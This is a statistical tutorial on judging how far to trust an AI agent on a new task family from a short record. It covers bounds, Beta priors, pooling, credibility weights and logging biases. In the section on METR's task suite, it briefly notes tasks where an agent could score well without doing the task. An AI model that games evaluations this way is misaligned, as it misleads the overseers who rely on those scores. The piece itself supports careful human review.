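# Estimating an AI agent's reliability on a new kind of task from a short track record

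## What a deployer needs to know about an agent on a new kind of task

An AI agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It can use those tools to send an email or issue a refund itself, where a chatbot would only draft the text. An organisation that runs an agent (a deployer) has to decide how much of the agent's work a person should check. Past results are a fair guide when the agent has done a kind of task hundreds of times, but for a new kind the deployer has at most a handful of results and must work out how to combine them with a much longer record on other kinds of task. Statisticians have met the same problem in medicine and sport, and most of their methods apply here too.

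A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, which a person or a program grades as a success or a failure. A task family is a group of tasks that the deployer treats as similar enough to share one success rate. The agent's track record is its graded runs, sorted by task family and by the version of the agent that produced them. Reliability, in the narrow sense, is the probability that one run on a task drawn from the family succeeds.

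In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" to mean more than a success rate. They measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it copes with faults and rewording (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its results (predictability) and how bad its failures are (safety). They fairly object that a success rate alone counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. But an estimate from a short record has to start with the success rate, because a dozen runs are too few to measure even that precisely.

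### How much review

The deployer chooses an autonomy level, a rule for which actions in a task family need a person's approval beforehand, which need review afterwards, and which need neither. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one may have a lot on a simple, well-bounded job. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

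A user acting as an operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit what it produces and can take over at any point. A consultant gives advice when the agent, which leads the work, asks for it. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or reaches a consequential action that needs approval. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

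The scientists, AI developers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 for an exchange on AI safety gave general guidance on where a new task family should start on such a scale and what should move it. Developers should use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of setting autonomy levels once. The agent then gains autonomy through its performance rather than receiving it by default. The amount of human checking should also depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. One reason to relax approval requirements is that people who confirm a long stream of prompts begin to confirm them without reading them.

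Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output but unacceptable if nobody does. Neither recommendation settles how much demonstrated performance is enough, which is largely a statistical question.

A hypothetical trading company runs an agent in its back office and has graded the agent's runs in five task families. The company now wants to give the agent a sixth family, customs forms, which it has tried 12 times without a failure.

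| Task family | Successes / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | 190 / 200 | 95% |
| Address changes | 147 / 150 | 98% |
| Refunds | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Supplier emails | 68 / 80 | 85% |
| Contract extraction | 48 / 60 | 80% |
| Customs forms (new) | 12 / 12 | 100% |

On its face the new family has the best record of the six. Should the company let the agent file customs forms without approval?

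### Why 12 out of 12 proves little

Suppose the agent's true success rate on customs forms is only 80%, the same as its rate on contract extraction. It would then have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of completing 12 forms in a row. At 90%, its rate on refunds, the chance would be 28%. So an agent too unreliable to handle customs forms unsupervised could still complete 12 in a row.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the true probability that a run fails, and assume that the runs are independent. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and 12 in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^12. The higher p is, the less likely the clean record becomes. To find the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out, fix a small probability, by convention 5%, and solve

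(1 − p)^12 = 0.05.

Taking the twelfth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.779, so p ≈ 0.221. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 22%. An agent that gets about 22% of customs forms wrong would still produce this record one time in twenty.

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation for n above 30, and note that even at n = 20 it gives 15% against an exact 14%. At n = 12 it gives 25% against 22%, which is good enough for a first look and errs on the cautious side. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had reported series of keyhole operations with no major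 injuries to blood vessels. The true rate of such injuries could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies trained by reinforcement learning, separates two numbers that are easy to confuse, the confidence level and the reliability threshold. The confidence level (95% above) concerns the uncertainty of estimating a failure rate from a finite sample. The reliability threshold is the failure rate the deployer will tolerate, which depends on the consequences of a failure. Lowering the confidence level to 90% reduces the bound for customs forms from 22% to 17.5%, but it doesn't change the threshold or make the agent any better at customs forms.

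Once the threshold is fixed, the same formula gives the number of runs without a failure that the deployer needs. Bringing the 95% bound on the failure rate to 10% or below takes 29 such runs, 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 299. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, accordingly plans on a few hundred runs per test condition to support the claim that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time. These figures also assume that no run fails. If the company's agent failed on its thirteenth customs form, the exact bound would rise from 22% to about 32%.

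The 22% figure also assumes that the 12 forms are independent. If they all came from one exporter shipping the same goods to the same port, they provide less evidence about customs forms in general than 12 independent forms would, and 22% is too optimistic.

### Counting with a Beta distribution

The bound is a single worst-case figure, and it doesn't account for anything the deployer knew before the first run. A Beta distribution can represent both a best guess and prior knowledge. It is a probability distribution over a success rate q, from 0 to 1, with parameters a and b. Its density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). One can read a and b as running counts of successes and failures.

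The Beta distribution is convenient because it is easy to update with new data. The probability of seeing s successes and f failures is proportional to q^s × (1 − q)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the Beta density, which adds the exponents, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). After each run, a success adds one to a and a failure adds one to b.

The two counts also show how much evidence supports an average. Schachter's *Earned Autonomy*, which describes a permission system for agents in small game studios, compares Beta(9, 1) with Beta(90, 10). Both have a mean of 0.90, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for the first and 3 for the second. A deployer who looked only at the mean would treat a barely tested agent like a proven one.

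The difficulty with a record like 12 out of 12 is choosing the prior, the starting point for the count. A common choice is Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. Twelve successes turn it into Beta(13, 1), with a mean of 13/14, or 93%, and a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 21%. Another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), leads to a mean of 96% and an upper bound of about 15%. Statisticians often describe both priors as noninformative, and the difference would hardly show after a few hundred runs with some failures among them. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that the choice has a large effect on the answer when no failure has occurred. Both priors also put half their weight on success rates below 50%, which is a strange assumption for an agent that succeeds at least 80% of the time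 on everything else it does.

Winkler and colleagues propose starting from what one already believes, and their example is close to the company's problem. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a dye that makes tissue visible in a scan) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye reacts. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. They instead start from a Beta distribution whose mean is the old dye's risk and which leaves a 5% chance that the new dye is more than five times as dangerous. After the 167 patients, the upper bound is 0.11%. This is much lower than 1.8%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the belief that the new dye resembles the old one, so the bound is wrong if that belief is wrong.

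They also warn against using a cautious bound in further calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she really had the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3% with the mean of their Beta distribution. The cautious input had made the disorder look a third as likely. A trading company could make the same kind of mistake if it budgeted for staff using the bound, which is meant for asking how bad things might be. It would expect reviewers to correct 22 of the next 100 customs forms, whereas the mean of Beta(13, 1) gives about 7.

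### Two simple answers

The company could judge customs forms on their 12 runs alone, which statisticians call no pooling. Schachter's system does this, with a separate Beta count for each category of task. A new category starts at Beta(1, 1) however well the agent has done elsewhere. Schachter separated the counts because early versions kept one score per agent, and an agent that had earned trust on routine work went on to take novel and risky actions without asking. Separate counts prevent that, but they discard the other 590 runs and base the decision on very little evidence. Twelve approvals without edits would bring customs forms to Beta(13, 1), which just clears Schachter's thresholds for acting without approval, even though the same record cannot exclude a 22% failure rate. A separate check on the stakes might still hold the action back.

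The company could also merge all the runs, which is called complete pooling. The five established families have 543 successes in 590 runs, or 92.0%. Adding the customs forms brings the total to 555 in 602, or 92.2%. With that many runs, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, but invoice matching, address changes, supplier emails and contract extraction all have rates in the table outside that range. The merged figure is a precise estimate of the average over whatever mix of work the agent happened to do. If the company had logged 2,000 invoice runs at the same 95%, the five-family figure would have been 94.3%, even though the agent was no better at any task.

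Merging also gives almost no weight to the only direct evidence, the agent's record on 12 customs forms. If the agent had failed on all 12, the merged rate would still be 90.2%.

The spread between task families can be far wider than in the invented table. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 email and office tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% overall, but it passed 8 of 9 tasks on organising folders and 2 of 12 on writing calendar entries. Stronger models have appeared since, and each configuration attempted each task only once, but someone who used 33.5% to plan for either kind of work would have been badly wrong.

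Separate estimates from short records generally exaggerate differences in ability, because they include luck, and merged estimates understate them. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, shows both errors on baseball data. Roberto Clemente made 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, a rate of 0.400. Merging the records of all 18 players in the data set gives each of them an estimate of about 0.27. Over the rest of the season, Clemente made 127 hits in 367 at-bats, a rate of 0.346, which is between the two estimates.

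The more the task families really differ, the less the estimate for customs forms should rely on the pool, which is the evidence from the other families. If all five had success rates within a point or two of 92%, the company could use 92% for customs forms with little error. Their rates range from 80% to 98%, so the pool makes some values for customs forms more plausible than others but is not enough to determine the rate. The company therefore needs a credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the family's own runs.

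## Building the track record and sorting it into task families

A credibility weight combines counts of successes and failures, so any mistake in logging or sorting the company's runs carries over into the estimate. Building a good track record is mostly clerical work. The company should record eight things about each run at the time, because nobody can reconstruct most of them later.

| Field | Entry for one customs form | Use |
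|---|---|---|
| Task | Declaration 7, first attempt | Separates new tasks from repeats |
| Task family | Customs forms | Decides which runs count together |
| Model and scaffold version | Model release, prompt and tool versions | Identifies the agent that did the work |
| Who chose the task | Nobody: next in the queue | Exposes a run of easy cases |
| Who graded it | A customs clerk | Lets someone check the grader |
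| Outcome | Success | Supplies the count |
| Severity of any failure | None | Separates a typing slip from a seized shipment |
| Human involvement | None | Separates the agent's work from a colleague's |

The severity field is an easy way to address Rabanser and colleagues' objection to bare success rates. The company should fix the severity scale beforehand. Otherwise a clerk may call a wrong tariff code trivial when the customs office misses it and serious when the office impounds the goods, although the agent made the same mistake both times. The log should also include runs that crashed or were cancelled, because without them the success rate will cover only the runs that got far enough to grade.

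### Three biases in the log

When people choose which cases to hand over, they tend to pick the ones they expect to go well. If the clerks gave the agent the 12 simplest customs forms and did the awkward ones themselves, the 12 successes are evidence only about simple forms.

Selection of this kind can spoil an experiment. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recruited 57 software developers from August 2025 to find out how much AI speeds up their work. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. They expected AI to help most on those tasks, so the selection probably made AI look less useful than it was. The direction of the bias depends on what the person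 choosing stands to gain or lose, so the log needs to show who chose. It is better still to give the agent every third form that arrives, so that the clerks have no choice to make.

A run can also end well because somebody rescued it. If a clerk notices a wrong tariff code, corrects it and files the form, a log of final results will show a success for the agent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, counts any task completed after a human intervention as assisted, even if the machine did the last stretch alone. This rule suits office agents equally well. The survey also recommends storing what the machine proposed separately from what happened. The company could then grade the form that the agent would have filed. That is fairer than counting every intervention as a failure, since a nervous clerk may step in when nothing is wrong.

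People often help agents past difficulties, usually without taking over or editing the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on developing a language model with the help of AI agents, covers 588 tasks in which staff recalled a difficulty and how they got past it. Human help got 76% of these tasks moving again, and the agent recovered by itself in 23%. People took over the work in only 0.7% of cases and edited part of it in 3.2%. Far more often, they supplied context or clarified the requirements (35%), or diagnosed the fault or changed the method (another 35%). A log that recorded only takeovers would have missed nearly all of this help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers similarly report that more than half of their agents' successes on tasks of four to eight human hours needed at least one intervention.

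Human help can greatly increase an agent's success rate. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, the model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 6.7% of tasks at one level when it worked alone and on 66.7% when a person could take over. The gains were much smaller when agents had to ask for help themselves, because they seldom asked. A company that recorded the higher rate and then withdrew the person would see far more failures than it expected.

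If someone helps by commenting after the agent has finished, the agent may start again, and the log then has to separate the two runs. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) does this for a coding agent by pairing each human comment with the follow-up work it prompted. The company should grade the first run on what the agent delivered before the comment and count the second run as assisted.

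Programs that check an agent's work automatically are less reliable than they seem. *Veritas* (2026) audited the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and found that the checking programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In another benchmark, DeepSWE, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to an incomplete version of the reference solution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. On WebArena, 21.7% of those failures were acceptable work that the answer-matching rule had rejected. On AssistantBench, the same share came from broken tasks, some of which relied on search engines that no longer existed. Human graders make mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that human annotators had passed and judged 8 of them to be failures.

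Many deployers use a second language model as the grader. Its errors are at least correctable on average, by a formula from epidemiology that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let θ be the true success rate and p the share of runs that the judge passes. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge passes a run that truly succeeded (its sensitivity), and q₀ the probability that it fails a run that truly failed (its specificity). The judge passes some good runs and, by mistake, some bad ones, so

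p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would appear to score 60%, and one with a true rate of 95% would appear to score 87%. Because the judge's errors raise low scores and lower high ones, they also make task families look more alike than they are. To estimate these two error rates, a person has to grade a sample of the same runs.

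The correction does not work for a short record with no failures, which is what the company has. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. When such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could be almost anything. If a judge that catches one bad form in five had graded the 12 customs forms, an agent that got every form wrong would still have a 7% chance (0.8^12) of a perfect record, and the 22% bound on its failure rate would be worthless. A person should regrade all 12 forms, which would take an afternoon, and a random sample of the other 590 runs.

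All of these distortions can affect one set of figures. In its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours on a fixed set of test tasks from METR, about 3.5 hours for requests through Anthropic's programming interface, which came mostly from businesses, and 19 hours in the consumer app. Anthropic explains that users bring tasks they already expect to work, break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way. Claude also did the grading. A deployer who combines live and benchmark results is therefore mixing numbers that can differ by this much for the same model.

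### Repeated attempts at one task

Running an agent on the same customs form 12 times would produce 12 graded runs of only one task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give each task its own true success rate, ρ, to work out how useful repeated runs are. Suppose the agent attempts M different tasks N times each and the deployer averages the results.

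Two kinds of luck affect the average. On any one task the observed rate wobbles around ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N. This is within-task noise, and more attempts reduce it. The tasks themselves also vary in difficulty, so their true rates differ from one another with some variance τ². A different draw of tasks would have given a different average however often the agent repeated each one. Averaging over M independent tasks divides both parts by M:

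variance of the average = (τ² + mean of ρ(1 − ρ)/N) / M.

The number of attempts, N, appears only in the second term, so once that term is small, only adding new tasks makes the estimate much more precise.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data in which true success rates fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in about 48% of the 400 runs. The standard error, which measures the typical error of an estimate, is 0.073 when the calculation accounts for which runs share a task. This gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Treating the runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, which understates the margin at about 5 points.

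The formula also shows that a fixed number of runs gives a more precise estimate when spread over more tasks. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and the mean of ρ(1 − ρ) is 1/6. Attempting 20 tasks once each then gives an expected standard error of 0.112. Twenty attempts at each task would reduce it to 0.068, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 0.065. Attempting 400 different tasks once each would give 0.025, the figure that the careless calculation wrongly produced.

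If the company's 12 successes had come from four customs forms tried three times each, they would be much weaker evidence of reliability. In the worst case, the agent either always or never gets a given form right, so the 12 successes count as only four. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be 53% instead of 22%.

Repeats are still useful for showing where failures fall. An agent with an 80% success rate may fail one time in five on every form, or it may fail every time on a fifth of the forms. In the second case, the company can look for what the failed forms have in common and send forms of that kind to a clerk. But Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeats can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Their formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work the deployer cares about, which isn't true of the 12 simplest forms in the office.

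### A record belongs to a model with its scaffold

A model needs a scaffold to do tasks such as filing a customs form, and changing the scaffold can change the results, so a track record reflects both the model and its scaffold. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR ran five models on the same tasks under its old and new evaluation software. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old software, apparently because its scaffold and prompts suited them.

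Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much the scaffold matters on a larger scale. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. The leaderboard data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with many combinations missing. Hardy and colleagues split the variation in results into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the task and the ways these interact. From the parts they calculated a ranking reliability between 0 and 1:

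ranking reliability = signal / (signal + noise).

Signal is the variance due to lasting differences between the items on a ranked list, and noise is the variance that could reorder them if someone repeated the evaluation with other tasks or scaffolds. An advantage that depends on a particular scaffold is signal if the list ranks complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but noise if the list ranks models alone.

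On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, ranking reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed systems but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Adding more tasks would hardly improve reliability for models alone. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites and reliability was lowest, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from having tried just two scaffolds.

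This is fairly good news for the trading company, which runs one fixed system and doesn't need to know how its model would perform in another. But its 602 runs are evidence about that system only. If the company swaps the model or rewrites the prompts, the old runs become evidence about a related agent and should count for less.

Hardy and colleagues also compared drawing all the tasks from one benchmark with spreading the same number across all nine. The projected reliability of a ranking of models across varied work was about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. A model that happens to suit one benchmark will keep its advantage on more tasks from that benchmark, but using several benchmarks averages such advantages out. For much the same reason, the company would learn little from two thousand more invoices about how its agent handles unfamiliar work.

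These coefficients measure how reliable the rankings are, so 0.99 doesn't mean that an agent succeeds 99% of the time. If every task on a benchmark became harder by the same amount, all the scores would fall but the order would stay the same. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the reliability of the scores themselves and found it substantially lower than that of the rankings on every benchmark. The company can use a stable leaderboard to help choose between two agents, but not to estimate how many customs forms the chosen agent will get wrong.

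### Which family does a task belong to?

The company can classify the agent's next customs form as a customs form, as a job of extracting facts from documents, or as back-office work. The agent has succeeded on 12 of 12 customs forms, 48 of 60 contract extractions and 555 of 602 runs overall, so past results suggest a success rate of 100%, 80% or 92%, depending on the classification. If the company classified the form more narrowly, by port and type of goods, it could end up with no past results to use.

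Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is an old objection to defining probability as the frequency of an event within a class, since every event belongs to many classes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that rival definitions have the same problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Hájek thinks some versions avoid it, but only by constraining probabilities so little that they no longer explain why anyone should act on those probabilities.

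Hájek argues that an event has no single true probability, because probability is always conditional. The form has one chance of success given that it is a customs form and another given that it is back-office work, and these don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which conditional probability should guide a decision.

A deployer can't settle the choice of reference class by calculation either. Winkler and colleagues chose a reference class when they started their estimate for a new contrast dye from the record of the old one, and they had medical reasons for doing so. The company likewise needs reasons based on the tasks themselves for its choice of task family, and it should quote every success rate with the family it refers to.

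### Drawing the boundaries before looking at outcomes

The reasons have to come from facts about the tasks that the company knows before it sees any results. The company can sort the tasks by four such facts.

1. List the tools and permissions that each task needs. Tasks that share tools will tend to break together when a tool changes.
2. Write down how the agent is most likely to fail, for instance by misreading a document, by choosing the wrong record or by sending a message it shouldn't.
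3. Note who or what can check the result, and how soon. A success rate means something different where errors surface within a minute and where they surface after a year.
4. Estimate what a typical error costs. One success rate, and later one autonomy level, can't serve both trivial and ruinous mistakes.

Tasks that match on all four go into one family. The company should then write a definition short enough for a newcomer to apply, and have a second person use it to sort a batch of tasks without seeing the outcomes. Where the two people disagree, the definition is too vague. After that, the boundaries should stay fixed until a scheduled review, because wrong boundaries can spoil an estimate even when the statistics are good.

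In the invented company, invoice matching and contract extraction both depend on reading documents correctly. They stay in separate families because the agent can check an invoice against a purchase order at once, while a missed clause in a contract may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Customs forms also start from documents, but the agent files them with a government office that can hold up a shipment. No existing family matches customs forms on all four counts, so they become a sixth family.

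If tasks are sorted into families after the outcomes are known, the boundaries may reflect luck rather than real differences between tasks. Suppose the agent's 80 supplier emails, which had a success rate of 85%, went to ten suppliers, eight emails each. Even if the agent is equally good with all ten, it has a 27% chance (0.85^8) of a perfect record with each one. Two or three suppliers would probably show 100%, and a manager who wanted to relax the rules somewhere could easily find a reason why those suppliers are different. Someone could also make the agent's record on customs forms look better than it is by deciding that a failed form was "not really a customs form".

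### By hand, by wording or by results

Sorting by hand is the best method for a company with a few dozen kinds of task, because people know things about tools and costs that aren't in any task description. However, it is slow, and the results depend on who does it.

A deployer with thousands of kinds of task may prefer to sort them by text similarity. A program converts each task description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. This is quick and consistent, and it doesn't require data on how the tasks turned out. But wording is a poor guide to difficulty or stakes. Anthropic gives the example of "debugging", which can mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. Similarly, a request to refund a customer reads much the same whatever the amount. Text similarity can therefore produce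 a first draft of the families, which a person then splits according to the tools used, how the work is checked, and the stakes.

The remaining option, risk clustering, groups tasks by their results. Insurers do this to set prices. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) sorted 84 sectors of the economy into five risk groups by the death claims of the people insured in them. The standard technique, k-means, tries to form groups whose members are as close as possible to the group's average. Applied to raw results, it filled the best and worst groups with small and medium-sized sectors, because a small sector with no deaths looks very safe and a single death can move it from the best group to the worst.

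To fix this, they pulled each sector's result towards the overall average before grouping, and pulled harder where there was less data. The large sectors then occupied the extremes, and the groups became more stable. When a new year of data was added, the factor that sets a sector's price changed by 7.2% on average, compared with 14.5% and 16.6% for two versions of plain k-means. Nearly a quarter of the changes were still 10% or more.

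Plain clustering of the company's six success rates would put customs forms, at 100%, next to address changes, at 98%, though the two have little in common as work. The company would be choosing a comparison group based on 12 possibly lucky runs, then using that group to judge whether those runs were lucky. Pulling the raw rates towards the average first would reduce this circularity but not remove it. The method also can't place a kind of task that the agent has never tried. Clustering by results suits an insurer with 84 sectors and years of claims, which needs price bands more than explanations, but it is a bad way to place a new task family.

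### METR's 80 families

METR's test suite is a larger, real example of tasks sorted into families by hand. It has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 broadly similar tasks, and METR usually has a model attempt every task eight times. In version 1.1, 66 of the tasks are single steps of software work that take a person seconds, 157 are longer software tasks from a set called HCAST, and five are research-engineering problems from a set called RE-Bench. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the families. In one, the agent looks up simple facts on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. In another, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes), and in a third, it speeds up a program for testing trading strategies (8 hours).

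Families of such different sizes would distort a plain average, so Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the family counts four times as much as a single-task family, rather than 16 times. This is a compromise between weighting every task equally, which would let large families dominate, and weighting every family equally, which would ignore the extra evidence in large ones.

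METR also accounts for task families when it estimates the margin of error. It uses a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times from random resamples of the data, and it resamples whole families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. This avoids treating one model's roughly 1,800 attempts as independent evidence. The intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, and METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

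A few related tasks can still have a large influence on the estimate. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the time horizon was about 12 hours on the full suite and about 7 hours without the 34 tasks that METR had made public. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench problems, which all involve making a piece of machine-learning code perform better, something Opus 4.6 was particularly good at.

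Revising the suite also changed the results. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could score well without doing the task. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new mix of tasks and random noise. METR concluded that it had to define more carefully which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. The trading company can do this for customs forms by writing a few lines on which ports, goods and exporters it expects in the coming year, and in what proportions. It should then draw the agent's next forms from that mix.

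## Weighting a short record against the wider pool: credibility formulas

Insurers have combined short records with longer ones for over a century, and their formulas suit the trading company almost unchanged. *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for actuaries (Mahler and Dean, 2001), gives the example of carpenters whose current rate for workers' compensation insurance is $10 per $100 of payroll, but whose recent claims suggest $5. The new rate is Z × $5 + (1 − Z) × $10, where Z is the credibility weight. Choosing Z is the hard part, but if it is 0.3, the carpenters would pay $8.50.

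### How insurers chose the weight

The oldest method, limited-fluctuation credibility, gives a record full weight once it is long enough that chance can't move it much. O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces it to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on workers' compensation. The actuary picks a margin and a probability, commonly a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of the expected number. If claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, a group that expects n claims has a standard deviation of √n. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so 1.645√n must be no more than 0.05n. The smallest n that satisfies this is

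n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

With 1,082 claims or more, Z is 1. With fewer, Z is √(n/1,082), so 100 claims get a weight of 0.30.

Mahler and Dean acknowledge that the margin and the probability are somewhat arbitrary, but say the method has been useful for decades. Doubling the margin to 10% lowers the threshold from 1,082 claims to 271. For an agent, the choice between counting successes and counting failures matters even more. Suppose its true success rate is 89.6%, the plain average of the five established families. It takes about 126 runs for the number of successes to have a 90% probability of falling within 5% of its expected value, so 12 runs would get a weight of 0.31. Meeting the same standard for the number of failures takes about 9,300 runs, so 12 runs would get a weight of 0.04.

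O'Reilly's *Problems with the approach*, from the same textbook, makes the more basic objection that the method considers only how reliable the group's own record is, when it should consider how much more reliable that record is than the pool.

Bühlmann (1967), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived a weight that makes this comparison. American actuaries were already using a formula of the same form, V/(V + k) for a volume of business V, and it worked well, but its theory was patchy. Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, explain that an exact Bayesian answer generally required calculations nobody could carry out, so Bühlmann looked for the best answer that was a straight-line function of the record. Bühlmann and Straub extended the result in 1970 to records with different amounts of data in each period. Their version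 counts units of exposure, such as insured vehicles or, for the company, runs, instead of years.

### The estimate with the smallest average error

The derivation assumes that the agent's task families are drawn from a larger population. Each family has a true success rate θ, which has mean μ and variance B across the population. B is called the between-family variance. The agent attempts n tasks from one family and succeeds on a share x of them. For a given θ, x has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/n. W is the average of θ(1 − θ) over all families, which is the average variance of a single run within a family.

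Bühlmann considers only estimates of the form a + bx and looks for the a and b with the smallest mean squared error. The error has two parts:

a + bx − θ = b(x − θ) + [a − (1 − b)θ].

The first part comes from luck in the n runs, and the second from relying on something other than the family's own record. Luck averages out to zero whatever θ is, so when one squares the error and takes the average, the product of the two parts disappears. What remains is

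mean squared error = b²W/n + (1 − b)²B + [a − (1 − b)μ]².

Setting a = (1 − b)μ makes the last term zero. The other two terms pull in opposite directions, since a larger b lets in more luck and a smaller b ignores more of the real difference between families. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, which means bW/n = (1 − b)B. Solving for b gives b = n/(n + W/B). With b renamed Z and W/B renamed K, the estimate is

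Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × pool mean, where Z = n/(n + K) and K = W/B.

The credibility constant K is the number of runs at which the family's own record and the pool receive equal weight, because n = K gives Z = 1/2. Actuaries call W the expected value of the process variance and B the variance of the hypothetical means.

Z rises with more runs, although it never quite reaches 1. It also rises when the real differences between families are larger, because the pool is then a worse guide to any one family, and it falls when runs are noisier. For success-or-failure data, the noise depends on the success rate θ. The variance of a single run is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.05 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

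If families don't differ at all, B is zero, K is infinite and the family's own runs get no weight, which amounts to merging all the runs. If families differ enormously, K is close to zero and the pool gets almost no weight, which is nearly the same as judging each family alone. Statisticians call anything in between partial pooling.

### Customs forms, step by step

The company needs three numbers from its five established families: μ, W and B. The first two are simple averages.

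| Task family | Runs | Success rate | Variance of one run | Sampling noise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | 200 | 0.95 | 0.0477 | 0.00024 |
| Address changes | 150 | 0.98 | 0.0197 | 0.00013 |
| Refunds | 100 | 0.90 | 0.0909 | 0.00091 |
| Supplier emails | 80 | 0.85 | 0.1291 | 0.00161 |
| Contract extraction | 60 | 0.80 | 0.1627 | 0.00271 |
| Average | | 0.896 | 0.0900 | 0.00112 |

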